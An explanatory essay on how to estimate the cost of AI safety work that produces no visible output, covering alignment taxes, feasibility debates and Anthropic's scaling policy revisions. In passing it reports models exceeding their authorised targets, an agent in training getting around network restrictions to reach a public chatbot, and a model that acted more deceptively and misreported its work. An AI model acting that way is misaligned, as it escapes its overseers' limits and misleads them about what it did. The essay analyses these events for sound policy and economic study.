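# Estimating the cost of safety work that produces no visible output, and how assumptions about feasibility shape the estimate

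## Why safety work can look like pure cost

Safety work without visible output aims to prevent harm, and when it succeeds it leaves no product, sale or event to count. AI developers do a good deal of it. They test models for dangerous behaviour, monitor them in use, prevent customers from using them in certain ways, and occasionally decide not to release one. This takes staff, computing power ("compute") and calendar time. Invoices cover only part of the cost, and there are no sales to set against any of it. Economists faced the same difficulty after governments made factories install pollution controls in the 1970s, and many of the methods for dealing with it come from that work.

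### Three cases

The first case is an evaluation that finds nothing. After its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. People had to design the tasks and a large model had to work through them to produce that zero. The result has some value in OpenAI's launch material, but it isn't a product that customers buy.

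An evaluation that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or the test may not cover the danger. The evaluation costs the same to run in either case. Some evaluations do find a problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation.

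A monitor is software that tracks what a model does and alerts staff when something looks wrong, and some monitors never fire. One at OpenAI did fire on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the alert came after 15 minutes and the training run was halted about two and a half hours later. On a day without an alert, such a monitor uses nearly the same compute and needs the same people on call, but there is no incident to report. A monitor that never fires may have had nothing to catch, or it may have missed something.

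The last case is a model that its developer does not release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it at the end of September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to act beyond the tasks it had authority to perform. *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (Anews, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was also better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation. In the weeks between, OpenAI had no sales of GPT-6.1 and its customers had no accidents with it, and nobody can say how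 many accidents there would have been if it had been released.

Some safety work is built into products that are sold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 with stricter safeguards against misuse for hacking and expects them to constrain some legitimate security testing. The cost is the work that customers do more slowly, do elsewhere or give up on, and the developer sees little of it.

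### Output per unit of input

Output, in the economist's sense, is what an organisation produces that somebody can count, usually because somebody pays for it. Inputs are what it uses to produce this: labour, equipment, compute. Measured productivity is the first divided by the second:

measured productivity = measured output ÷ input

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, all for product work, and each unit yields one unit of product. Productivity is 100 ÷ 100 = 1. The developer then moves 12 units from product work to safety tests. Output drops to 88, but the input is still 100 because the tests run on the same machines, so productivity falls 12%, to 88 ÷ 100 = 0.88. Productivity for the period is 0.88 whether the tests caught a flaw that would have taken the product off the market for a year or there was no flaw to catch.

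The same arithmetic applies outside AI. In *The Impact of Pollution Abatement Investment on Productivity Change*, Conrad and Morrison (1985) studied factories that had to buy equipment to cut their emissions, and described that equipment as "unproductive in terms of measured output". They noted that productivity studies do not treat cleaner air as an output, and that if it had a market price, the returns would partly offset the lost production. The numerator is zero because the work's product has no buyer, so it does not measure what the work is worth.

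One way to correct the ratio is to exclude safety resources from the input as well. The developer's ratio is then 88 ÷ 88 = 1, which correctly shows that its product teams are as efficient as before. But this leaves the 12 units out of both input and output, so a reader would not know that the tests used any resources. Neither ratio shows whether the developer should have run them.

The measured fall also depends on timing. If the same developer doubles in size the next year, to 200 units, and keeps the same share on tests, it puts 24 units into tests and produces 176. Its productivity is 0.88 again, so growth figures show no loss. Conrad and Morrison derived the general result that conventional measures understate productivity growth only while abatement equipment grows faster than output, and that the distortion is zero when the two grow at the same rate. The distortion was modest in the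 manufacturing data they examined. A firm that has always tested heavily can therefore look better on this measure than one that has just begun.

### What the developer gives up

The 12% figure assumes that the compute would otherwise have gone to average product work. Opportunity cost makes this assumption explicit, because it is the value of the best feasible alternative given up when a resource is used. Suppose the 12 units could have either trained a better coding tool worth $15 million to the developer or served existing customers for $10 million. The opportunity cost of the tests is then $15 million, not $25 million, because the same units could not have done both.

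A production possibility frontier shows such choices for the whole firm. It is the boundary of the combinations of outputs the firm can produce with given resources and technology. In the example, the two outputs are product and safety tests, and the frontier is a straight line on which they always add up to 100. The line runs from 100 units of product and no tests, through 88 units of product and 12 of tests, to no product and 100 units of tests. Each additional unit of testing means exactly one less unit of product.

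Real frontiers are probably curved, because a sensible manager cuts the least valuable product work first. If product output were ten times the square root of the compute behind it, moving 12 of 100 units to testing would reduce output from 100 to 93.8, or by 6.2%. A firm can also operate inside its frontier. If each unit of compute yielded one unit of output but 5 of the 100 units had been idle, using those 5 for testing would not have reduced output, and the full 12 would have reduced it from 95 to 88.

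All of these calculations compare the tests with a baseline, the situation without the safety measure, and assume that the developer could have chosen it. The feasible set consists of the alternatives that the estimator treats as available. If the law had forbidden the sale of untested models, "100 units of product and no tests" would not belong in the set, and $15 million would be the price of giving up an option the developer never had. People who arrive at high and low estimates are often really disagreeing about which alternatives belong in the set.

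It helps to keep three meanings of "cost" apart, since the same measure can be cheap in one and expensive in another:

- **Money spent.** If the developer rents 12 extra units at $1 million each, it spends $12 million and leaves its product work alone. If it moves 12 units that it already owns, it spends almost nothing new.
- **Resources used up.** Either way the tests consume 12 units of compute, plus the time of the people who run them. A licence fee paid to a regulator is money spent without any comparable use of resources: it moves from one party to another.
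- **Value given up.** For the units the developer already owns, this is the $15 million coding tool.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much the three can differ. Deciding to shelve it took some meetings and test runs. The compute used to train it was already gone, so it isn't part of the cost of holding the model back. Nearly all of that cost is the value given up by shelving the model, which doesn't appear on any invoice.

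### The alignment tax

AI researchers call much of this the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost of building an AI system that behaves as intended, compared with building an unaligned one. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate on AI safety took place, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, making the system behave as intended destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between a dangerous system and none. According to the entry, the real tax is probably somewhere in between.

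Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the cost into parts:

- The **development tax** is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for people who rate its answers. His rough guess for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was 5–20% of what it had cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath.
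- The **performance tax** is any loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. He suggested expressing it as the extra compute the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to get back to the same score.
- The **time-to-deployment tax** is the calendar time between a trained model and one fit to release. OpenAI needed about nine months for this with GPT-3 and later about three, because it could reuse data and code.

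The numbers are out of date, but the categories still fit these cases well. The evaluation is a development cost. A monitor that checks every action adds to the compute bill each time the model runs, so it is a performance cost. The gap between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 is mostly a time cost. The categories can overlap. A month of testing occupies researchers and also delays the launch, so an estimator has to avoid counting the same loss twice.

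Leike cared about the size of the tax because of competition. He argued that unless somebody enforces a standard on everyone, a developer that has a large tax will lose customers to one that does not, and that even 10% might be too much for models that customers can easily swap. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He conceded that the products differed in other ways, so the example doesn't prove the argument. He thought a far higher tax would be bearable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they have no customers to lose. If that research costs 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises the cost to 11%.

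The worry is still current. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, warned in its October 2026 filing to sell shares that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 despite this rivalry. That decision shows that a developer will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but it gives little idea of how large they would be.

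*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that the safety tax falls on everything a model does. If fewer than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk, a developer could reserve expensive safety measures for those tasks. If all tasks initially cost the same and these measures make 1% of them ten times as expensive, the total cost rises by 9%. The saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks in advance, which also has a cost.

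### Whether "tax" is the right word

The alignment tax mostly uses up labour and compute, whereas an ordinary tax moves money to the state. The LessWrong entry warns that the word "tax" can mislead because the alignment tax covers far more than money. A more serious complaint is that "tax" implies a pure loss. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some safety techniques make the product better. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The method made models less toxic and also much more useful, and the leading laboratories adopted it because they could not compete without it. Leike had noticed the same effect when people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

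Readers of the post objected in the comments that the technique both trains a model to be helpful, which raises its value, and trains it to refuse dangerous requests, which may lower its value a little. Suppose customers would pay 60 for the raw model, 100 for one trained only to help, and 97 for one trained to help and to refuse. The tax is minus 37 compared with the raw model, but plus 3 compared with the model trained only to help. The second comparison seems the better guide to opportunity cost, since a developer that can sell the helpful model would have little reason to sell the raw one. Another commenter argued that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to gain the same ability, the money it puts into alignment still carries a positive tax.

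Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. For GPT-6.1, the trade-off was between a model that persists when a task gets hard and one that stays within its authority. But a model that misreports what it has done is also a worse product, so OpenAI's delay was partly ordinary quality control.

### Who needs the estimate

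A developer needs an estimate of what safety work costs in order to budget. Anthropic's filing, as NDTV Profit summarises it, describes regular judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. A manager who makes such a call without a cost estimate is still trading safety against sales, but without knowing how much in sales the added safety costs. A regulator needs an estimate to justify a rule to the firms it binds and to the public, who may pay higher prices. Investors and outside analysts want one so they can compare firms. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counts nearly a third of the document as risk disclosure, but a list of risks is a poor guide to what a company gives up to prevent them.

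These users may need different figures for the same event. Suppose a customer who was waiting for GPT-6.1 signed with Anthropic in October. In OpenAI's budget, the whole contract is a cost. An analyst comparing the two companies would enter it twice, as a loss to OpenAI and a gain to Anthropic. A regulator concerned with society as a whole would treat most of it as a transfer and count as a cost only what the customer lost by taking its second choice.

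## Deciding which alternatives count as feasible

Opportunity cost has no definite size until somebody decides which alternatives are feasible. A developer's accounts can't settle this because they show only how it actually used its compute and staff.

### One set of tests, several costs

Take again the developer with 100 units of compute, 5 of them idle, and safety tests that need 12. The cost of the tests is the difference between two best cases:

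cost of the tests = most product feasible without the tests − most product feasible with them

An estimator who holds technology and organisation fixed assumes that the 5 idle units stay idle. All 12 units for the tests then come out of product work, so output falls from 95 to 83 and the estimated cost is 12. If the developer can redirect the idle units to the tests, only 7 units come out of product work, and the cost falls to 7. If its engineers can also redesign the tests to need half the compute, the tests use 6 units, only 1 of which comes out of product work, and the cost falls to 1.

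The figure of 7 assumes that the idle units would have stayed idle without the tests. That may be right if, for example, the machines are free only at night, when tests can run but few customers are online. But if the same machines could have done product work, the developer could have produced 100 units without the tests, and the cost goes back up to 12. An estimator who finds slack has to assume it is available in the baseline too, unless only the tests could use it.

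| What the estimator treats as possible | Most product without tests | Most product with tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 95 | 83 | 12 |
| Idle units can run tests only | 95 | 88 | 7 |
| Idle units can run tests only, and engineers can halve the compute for tests | 95 | 94 | 1 |
| Idle units can run tests or do product work | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Idle units can do either, and engineers can halve the compute for tests | 100 | 94 | 6 |

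The redesigned tests also have to catch the same faults as the old ones. If they use half the compute but miss a third of those faults, the reduction in compute isn't a saving, because the developer is also getting less safety.

Savings that are possible one at a time may not be possible together. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, the political philosopher David Wiens (2014) imagines a reform that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to meet each requirement separately but not all four together, because meeting one can use up resources needed for the others. The developer could face the same problem. If only one engineer can reschedule the idle machines or redesign the tests, and there is time for only one of these jobs, the developer can reduce the cost to 7 by rescheduling or to 6 by redesigning,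 but cannot do both to reduce it to 1.

Removing an alternative can change the figure as much as adding one. If selling untested models is banned and the idle units run the tests, the formula gives 0 − 88 = −88, because the developer can't sell without the tests. A manager deciding whether to run the tests under the ban would want that figure, but a legislator deciding whether to keep the ban would want the 7, because the legislator can lift it.

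### What economists hold fixed

In practice, economists decide which alternatives count as feasible by convention, treating some variables as "given" and others as "free" depending on what they want to explain. In *The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set*, Tyler Cowen (2007) accepts that this may be useful for explaining how the world works, but objects that it leaves a gap when economists go on to make recommendations.

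Textbooks separate feasible alternatives from wishful ones with a budget constraint, a line showing the combinations of goods that a society can afford. Moving along the line counts as feasible because it only reallocates resources, whereas moving the line outwards would mean getting more for nothing. Cowen argues that this begs the question, because somebody owns or controls every resource on the line and has reasons for using it as they do now. Reallocating resources requires changing those people's incentives or constraints, and the diagram leaves out what that takes. The developer's production possibility frontier has the same gap. Going from 100 units of product and no tests to 88 units of product and 12 of tests looks like a small change on the frontier, but somebody has to get a product team to hand over its machines.

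Cowen's example is Milton Friedman's proposal to abolish milk price supports. The dairy lobby could object that this is utopian because it has never happened. Economists who dismiss other people's schemes as utopian need to explain why the same objection fails against Friedman's proposal, and they can't do that by appealing to the budget constraint.

So people can agree on facts and values and still disagree about what to do. Cowen imagines a classical liberal and a social democrat who both think that a welfare state with wise and benevolent rulers would be better than a small state but harder to achieve. The social democrat supports it anyway. The classical liberal doesn't, either because he thinks such rulers are much further out of reach or because he gives feasibility more weight. Cost estimates can divide people in the same way. Suppose two analysts agree on every number in the developer's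 accounts and agree that the tests are worth 9 units of product. One believes that the developer can put its idle machines to use, so he finds a cost of 7 and recommends the tests, while the other believes that it never will, finds a cost of 12 and recommends against them.

Cowen thinks feasibility is mostly a matter of degree. People could easily give another tenth of one percent of their income to charity, and it is utopian to expect everyone to give 70%, but there is no percentage in between at which giving becomes infeasible. The same goes for redesigning a test. Cutting its compute by 5% is probably routine engineering and cutting it by 95% is probably unrealistic, so an estimator who reports a single cost has chosen how large a cut to count as feasible.

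The view that Cowen calls "feasibilist" is at one end of the slope. It holds that whatever exists is already the best anybody could have achieved, once one counts the costs of bargaining and change. Cowen associates it with the Nobel laureate George Stigler, though as far as he could tell Stigler never put it in print. The budget constraint then shrinks to a single point, and cost estimates become meaningless. A developer that runs the tests could not have done otherwise, so the tests displaced nothing, and if it doesn't run them, they were impossible and have no cost to estimate.

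Hardly anyone holds that view, but it is easy to adopt a milder version, which assumes that the firm wastes nothing today and that anything resembling waste must have a purpose. This is sometimes true. The 5 idle units might be a reserve for days of heavy demand, in which case running tests on them risks an outage, and that risk belongs in the cost. As a general rule, however, the assumption prevents an estimator from ever finding that a safety measure cost little because the firm had slack. Economists relax it in frontier models, which they fit to data from many firms, by assuming only that the best performers waste nothing. The opposite extreme is no better, because an estimator willing to imagine tests that need no compute can show that safety costs nothing.

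Cowen points out that feasibility and probability are different: every face of a die is entirely feasible, though each has only a one in six chance of coming up. Weighting alternatives by their probabilities therefore doesn't give the opportunity cost, though a finance director could use the result as a forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer changes nothing, a 40% chance that it redirects the idle units, and a 10% chance that it also redesigns the tests. The expected cost is 0.5 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 units. If the developer is able to run the tests for 1 unit but will probably fail to do so, reporting the cost as 8.9 hides the option it had.

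Cowen's own modest remedy is for people to state their beliefs about feasibility openly, alongside their facts and values, so that they at least know what they disagree about. He had political disputes in mind, and as he says, nobody can rerun European history without Hitler. The remedy should work better for cost estimates, because a developer can run its tests on the idle machines for a week and see what happens.

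### Whether unwillingness is a constraint

Suppose the 5 idle units belong to a manager who could lend them but refuses. The tests then cost either 7 or 12, depending on whether her refusal counts as a constraint. Philosophers have debated the general problem for nearly twenty years, mostly in the context of political reform.

On the conditional-probability account, her refusal doesn't count. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed the account in 2007. As Wiens summarises it, they call an outcome feasible if it is sufficiently likely given that the relevant people try to bring it about. Holly Lawford-Smith developed the idea in 2013 and split it in two. Her yes-or-no test is very permissive and excludes little beyond what logic or the laws of nature rule out. Her second test ranks the remaining options by how likely they are to succeed if somebody tries, given softer limits such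 as money, technology and institutions:

degree of feasibility = probability of the outcome, given that the agent tries

If the manager tried to lend her machines, she would almost certainly succeed, so the tests cost 7. On this account, whether something is feasible is also a separate question from whether it will happen. Suppose a redesign of the tests would have an 80% chance of success if the manager attempted it, but there is only a 10% chance that she will. An outsider should then put the chance of getting a redesign at 8%, though its degree of feasibility is still 80%.

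The best reason for setting willingness aside is that otherwise people could excuse themselves by refusing. Wiens quotes Lawford-Smith, who did not want to let them "off the moral hook". *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes a practical point she added with Pablo Gilabert, that when people don't want to do something, we should look at their incentives. Both reasons also apply to estimating costs. If the manager's refusal raised the official cost of testing from 7 to 12, she could cite the higher figure as her reason for refusing.

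Wiens takes the other side, with qualifications. He extends the production possibility frontier to everything people need to change their situation, including working institutions and people who can bring themselves to act. People can convert some of these resources into others, within limits. A company can spend money on bonuses that make managers more cooperative, or use its present authority to write better rules for later. Resources used for one conversion aren't available for another. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if people can turn the resources they have now into resources that would let them achieve it. He doesn't claim that this condition is sufficient.

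Wiens's strongest argument concerns people who are willing to cooperate in principle and know that the stakes are high, but have no assurance that others will do their part. A decent but cautious person in that position may be unable to act, and Wiens sees no reason to call this a moral failing. He thinks economic cooperation between the world wars broke down in this way. An account of feasibility that simply assumes people try leaves such obstacles out. Wiens also appeals to ordinary speech. When a former Indian official said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in emissions, he meant that the government did not want to accept slower growth, not that going further was physically impossible.

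The two sides are closer than this suggests. Wiens treats a refusal as a constraint only when people find themselves incapable of choosing the option. Hamlin reports that in a related debate with the philosopher David Estlund, Wiens's test was whether somebody had repeatedly tried in good faith and failed. Hamlin concludes that neither man would call an action infeasible merely because the person lacks the motivation. A manager who has never tried to lend her machines therefore can't call lending them infeasible on either view, and the tests cost 7. If she had tried three times and her team had missed its deadlines each time, Wiens would have a case for putting the cost at 12. So would Lawford-Smith, since the manager's chance of success if she tried would be low.

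The accounts give less help when the unwilling person is somebody else. Hamlin cites Patrick Tomlin's phrase that "individual won'ts lead (in some sense) to collective can'ts". If an action needs ten people and two won't take part, the other eight can't perform it. Lawford-Smith allows for this by treating other people's motives as part of the context in which an agent acts. The same refusal can therefore be a constraint in one estimate and not in another, depending on who is choosing. Because an estimate is meant to inform somebody's choice, it should leave out that person's own reluctance, which it might change, but include the reluctance of people they can't influence.

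The same principle applies to a government that is unwilling to regulate. Suppose a developer that tests alone loses 7 units of product and another 10 in sales to rivals that don't test. If the government won't require everyone to test, the developer has to take that as given and count the full 17 as the cost of testing. A government estimating the cost of a common rule can't use the 17, because its own inaction accounts for the extra 10. Under a common rule, no developer gains customers by skipping the tests, so this developer would lose 7.

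### Judgements to declare

Wiens maintains that an analysis of feasibility has no moral content, because whether people can achieve something is separate from whether they should. Hamlin doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly where motives are involved, because people's motives depend partly on their moral beliefs. Whoever is right, a cost estimator has to choose which constraints to accept, and those choices favour some people over others. Statutes that use the word "feasible" may settle some of these choices. The estimator needs to declare the rest, three of which affect the estimate most.

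The estimator should name the people whose behaviour the estimate holds fixed. Assuming that product managers keep their machines makes the safety team look expensive, while treating the machines as available makes the managers look obstructive. Neither description is neutral, and an estimator can avoid choosing between them by reporting that the tests cost 7 and the present division of machines costs another 5.

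The period matters because more can be changed over ten years than in a week. Suppose redesigning the tests takes 15 units of product work once and lowers their cost from 7 units a quarter to 1. The redesign raises the total cost over one quarter from 7 units to 16, but lowers the total over a year from 28 to 19. A regulator who looks only at the first quarter will conclude that safety is expensive, and so will a manager who expects to change jobs before the second quarter. Longer periods usually give lower but less reliable estimates. Wiens doubts that anybody can locate the feasibility frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term.

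Finally, the estimator should say whether they assumed that present practice is efficient, and on what evidence. A record of machine use over several months would show whether the 5 units are slack or a reserve. Without that record, the assumption can raise the cost in the example by as much as 5 units.

A usable declaration can be as short as one sentence: "The tests reduce output by 7 units of product a quarter, assuming that product teams lend their idle machines, nobody redesigns the tests this year, and competitors do not change their behaviour." A reader who rejects one of these assumptions can then see which part of the estimate to distrust.

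### Rivals' conduct in Anthropic's scaling policy

Assumptions about other people's behaviour matter most when those people are competitors. Anthropic changed such an assumption in writing when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the older versions, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of capability and the required safeguards weren't ready. This commitment did not depend on whether competitors would pause too.

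Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, made the promise to delay conditional. Anthropic described a collective action problem in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this scenario had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, so its assumption about rivals was a forecast.

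An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in different competitive situations. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which in February meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
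| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's argument is about the last situation, which the company doesn't list but which remains once the others are ruled out. In the third, Anthropic treats a rival's practice as evidence of what is feasible and roughly what it costs, which is more solid than an engineer's guess about a safeguard that nobody has built.

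A pause by Anthropic alone was feasible throughout in the ordinary sense, because the company would almost certainly have succeeded if it had tried to stop training a model. Keeping the risk from the whole industry low by pausing alone may be infeasible, since that depends on people whom Anthropic doesn't control. The argument for version 3.0 concerns this second outcome, and it resembles Wiens's case of the willing person who has no assurance about others. The argument is also about benefits as much as costs, because Anthropic claims that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, in which case pausing would be a bad idea even if it cost nothing.

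Critics objected to the change itself. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive, and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promises to depend on other companies, it could have said so at the start. The post's writer, who takes significant responsibility for the change, replied in effect that it had, since Anthropic could always revise the policy and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the writer conceded that readers could easily think the company had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was to blame for this.

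The estimate depends on whether Anthropic's old promise made a release without the required safeguards infeasible. By the standard that applied to the reluctant manager, it did not, because Anthropic wrote the rule and could rewrite it. An outside analyst should therefore have used the example's cost of 7 units for the safeguards both before and after February. The rewrite changed how much of that cost Anthropic had promised to bear when a careless rival was close. If the promise had been a real constraint, like the law against selling untested models, safeguards that permitted a release would have been worth 88 units to the developer while it applied, and the same safeguards would have cost 7 once it no longer did.

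Later versions soften the wording but keep the structure. In April, Anthropic issued version 3.1, which it described as clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 8 July, contains the same three promises and adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases they don't cover. That keeps a unilateral pause among the alternatives without committing Anthropic to it. The definition of a highly capable model also changed. Anthropic now looks for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. The policy was revised four times in under five months, so an estimate that treats the text as fixed for a year rests on a strong assumption.

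One part of the policy comes close to the declaration an estimator should make. If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because other developers' systems pose risks anyway, it must publish its reasoning. This includes how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument about other developers plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The assumption about rivals may still be wrong, but outsiders can check the published reasoning.

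The assumption that rivals' conduct is fixed may well be wrong, because rivals respond to what Anthropic does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this but argues that Anthropic also induces others to race by racing to stay ahead. If either is right, rivals' conduct depends partly on the choice under study. The developer that loses 17 units by testing alone and 7 if everyone tests has an expected cost of 17 − 10q, where q is the chance that its example persuades the others. At q = 0.3 the cost is 14 units, so holding rivals fixed overstates it by 3.

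Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are mostly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. Only the first bears on feasibility, because it assumes that those states wouldn't stop. Cowen's advice to state the two kinds of belief separately would help, since a reader who shares Amodei's values might still disagree about what other governments can be brought to do. Amodei does, however, believe that slowing down is both possible and necessary. His essay proposes legislation to govern the pace of development, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing its own policy framework.

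On 30 November Anthropic went further and, acting alone, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, the delay is six weeks, until January, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. This is much less than a halt to development, but an analyst who had read the February policy as proof that Anthropic could not hold back alone would have left this option out of the feasible set.

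## Counting staff, compute and other direct spending

After stating which alternatives are feasible, the estimator counts the resources that safety work uses directly. This involves setting a baseline, listing the developer's activities, deciding which of them count as safety, counting the hours of staff and compute they use, pricing those hours, and reporting a range. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is over the baseline and what counts as safety, because safety work shares people and machines with the developer's other work.

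### From a list of activities to a range

The baseline is usually a developer that does some testing and security work, because even a company with no concern for public safety would check that its product works and protect its models from thieves. The estimate should exclude that much testing and security. Whether to exclude work that the law already requires depends on the purpose of the estimate. A regulator who wants the cost of an additional rule would include that work in the baseline, while an investor who wants a company's total safety spending would count it. The estimator has to use the same baseline for every item on the list.

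Suppose managers at a developer preparing a launch want to know how much safety adds to the cost. The estimator lists four activities and asks each team how much of its work it would still do if nobody were worried about safety. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

| Activity | Staff hours | GPU-hours | Part the developer would do anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 4,000 | 200,000 | None |
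| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | 1,000 | 500,000 | None |
| Protecting the model from theft | 6,000 | 0 | Two-thirds |
| Testing for ordinary bugs | 5,000 | 100,000 | All |

The whole list takes 16,000 staff hours and 800,000 GPU-hours. Safety adds 7,000 of those staff hours and 700,000 of those GPU-hours. At assumed prices of $200 per staff hour and $2 per GPU-hour, safety costs $1.4 million in staff and $1.4 million in compute, for a total of $2.8 million. An estimator who forgot to subtract the baseline would report $4.8 million.

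The two-thirds is a guess, and the teams that supplied it may have reasons to overstate or understate it. If the developer would have done all the theft protection anyway, the safety staff hours fall to 5,000, and if it would have done none, they rise to 11,000. The price of compute is also uncertain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Combining the extremes gives a total of about $2.1 million to $4.3 million. The judgement about theft protection accounts for $1.2 million of that range and the price of compute for $1.05 million. Readers need both figures to know which assumption to check first.

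Equipment that lasts several years needs spreading. If the developer pays K for a test environment that will last n years, and could earn interest at rate r on the money, the yearly charge is:

annual cost = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A $3 million environment that lasts three years costs about $1.21 million a year when the expense is spread evenly over those years at 10% interest. Charging the full $3 million to the first year would make safety look expensive at the start and nearly free afterwards. The rental price of a chip normally includes electricity and a share of the building, so adding a separate line for power would count that cost twice. Estimates of staff costs are often too low because salaries leave out stock grants and managers' time.

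Sometimes the records give only the number of calculations a job needed, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Denain and Wu convert these into dollars with the following formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. On that chip, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a round of safety training that needs 10^23 operations takes about 112,000 GPU-hours and costs $225,000. Over their ranges of 15–35% utilisation and $1.50–3.00 an hour, the same job costs between $120,000 and $560,000. Safety tests probably fall towards the expensive end, because a model uses chips less efficiently when answering questions than when training. Researchers also leave chips idle between experiments and lose time to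 failed jobs. The hours a team reserved are therefore a better measure of cost than the operations it completed.

### Work that serves two purposes

Engineers can use the same environment to test whether an AI agent stays within its authority and whether it finishes the job. Spending on the environment is a joint cost, meaning that it serves safety and another purpose at once, and the facts don't determine a single way to split it.

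Suppose a useful model alone would cost 80, the safety work alone 50, and both together 100. Doing both together saves 80 + 50 − 100 = 30, and the usual rules for dividing the total cost differ in how they allocate that saving.

| Rule | Safety pays | Model pays | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 100 − 80 = 20 | 80 | How much would the developer save by dropping the safety work and keeping the model? |
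| Stand-alone | 50 | 100 − 50 = 50 | How much would the safety work cost with no model project to share with? |
| Shapley value | (20 + 50) ÷ 2 = 35 | 65 | How can two budgets share the saving of 30 equally? |

A developer that will build the model anyway should use the 20, because that is what it gives up by adding safety work. The 50 matters to a government institute considering doing the work itself, without the developer's engineers and machines. It would also matter to the developer if it dropped the model but wanted to continue the research.

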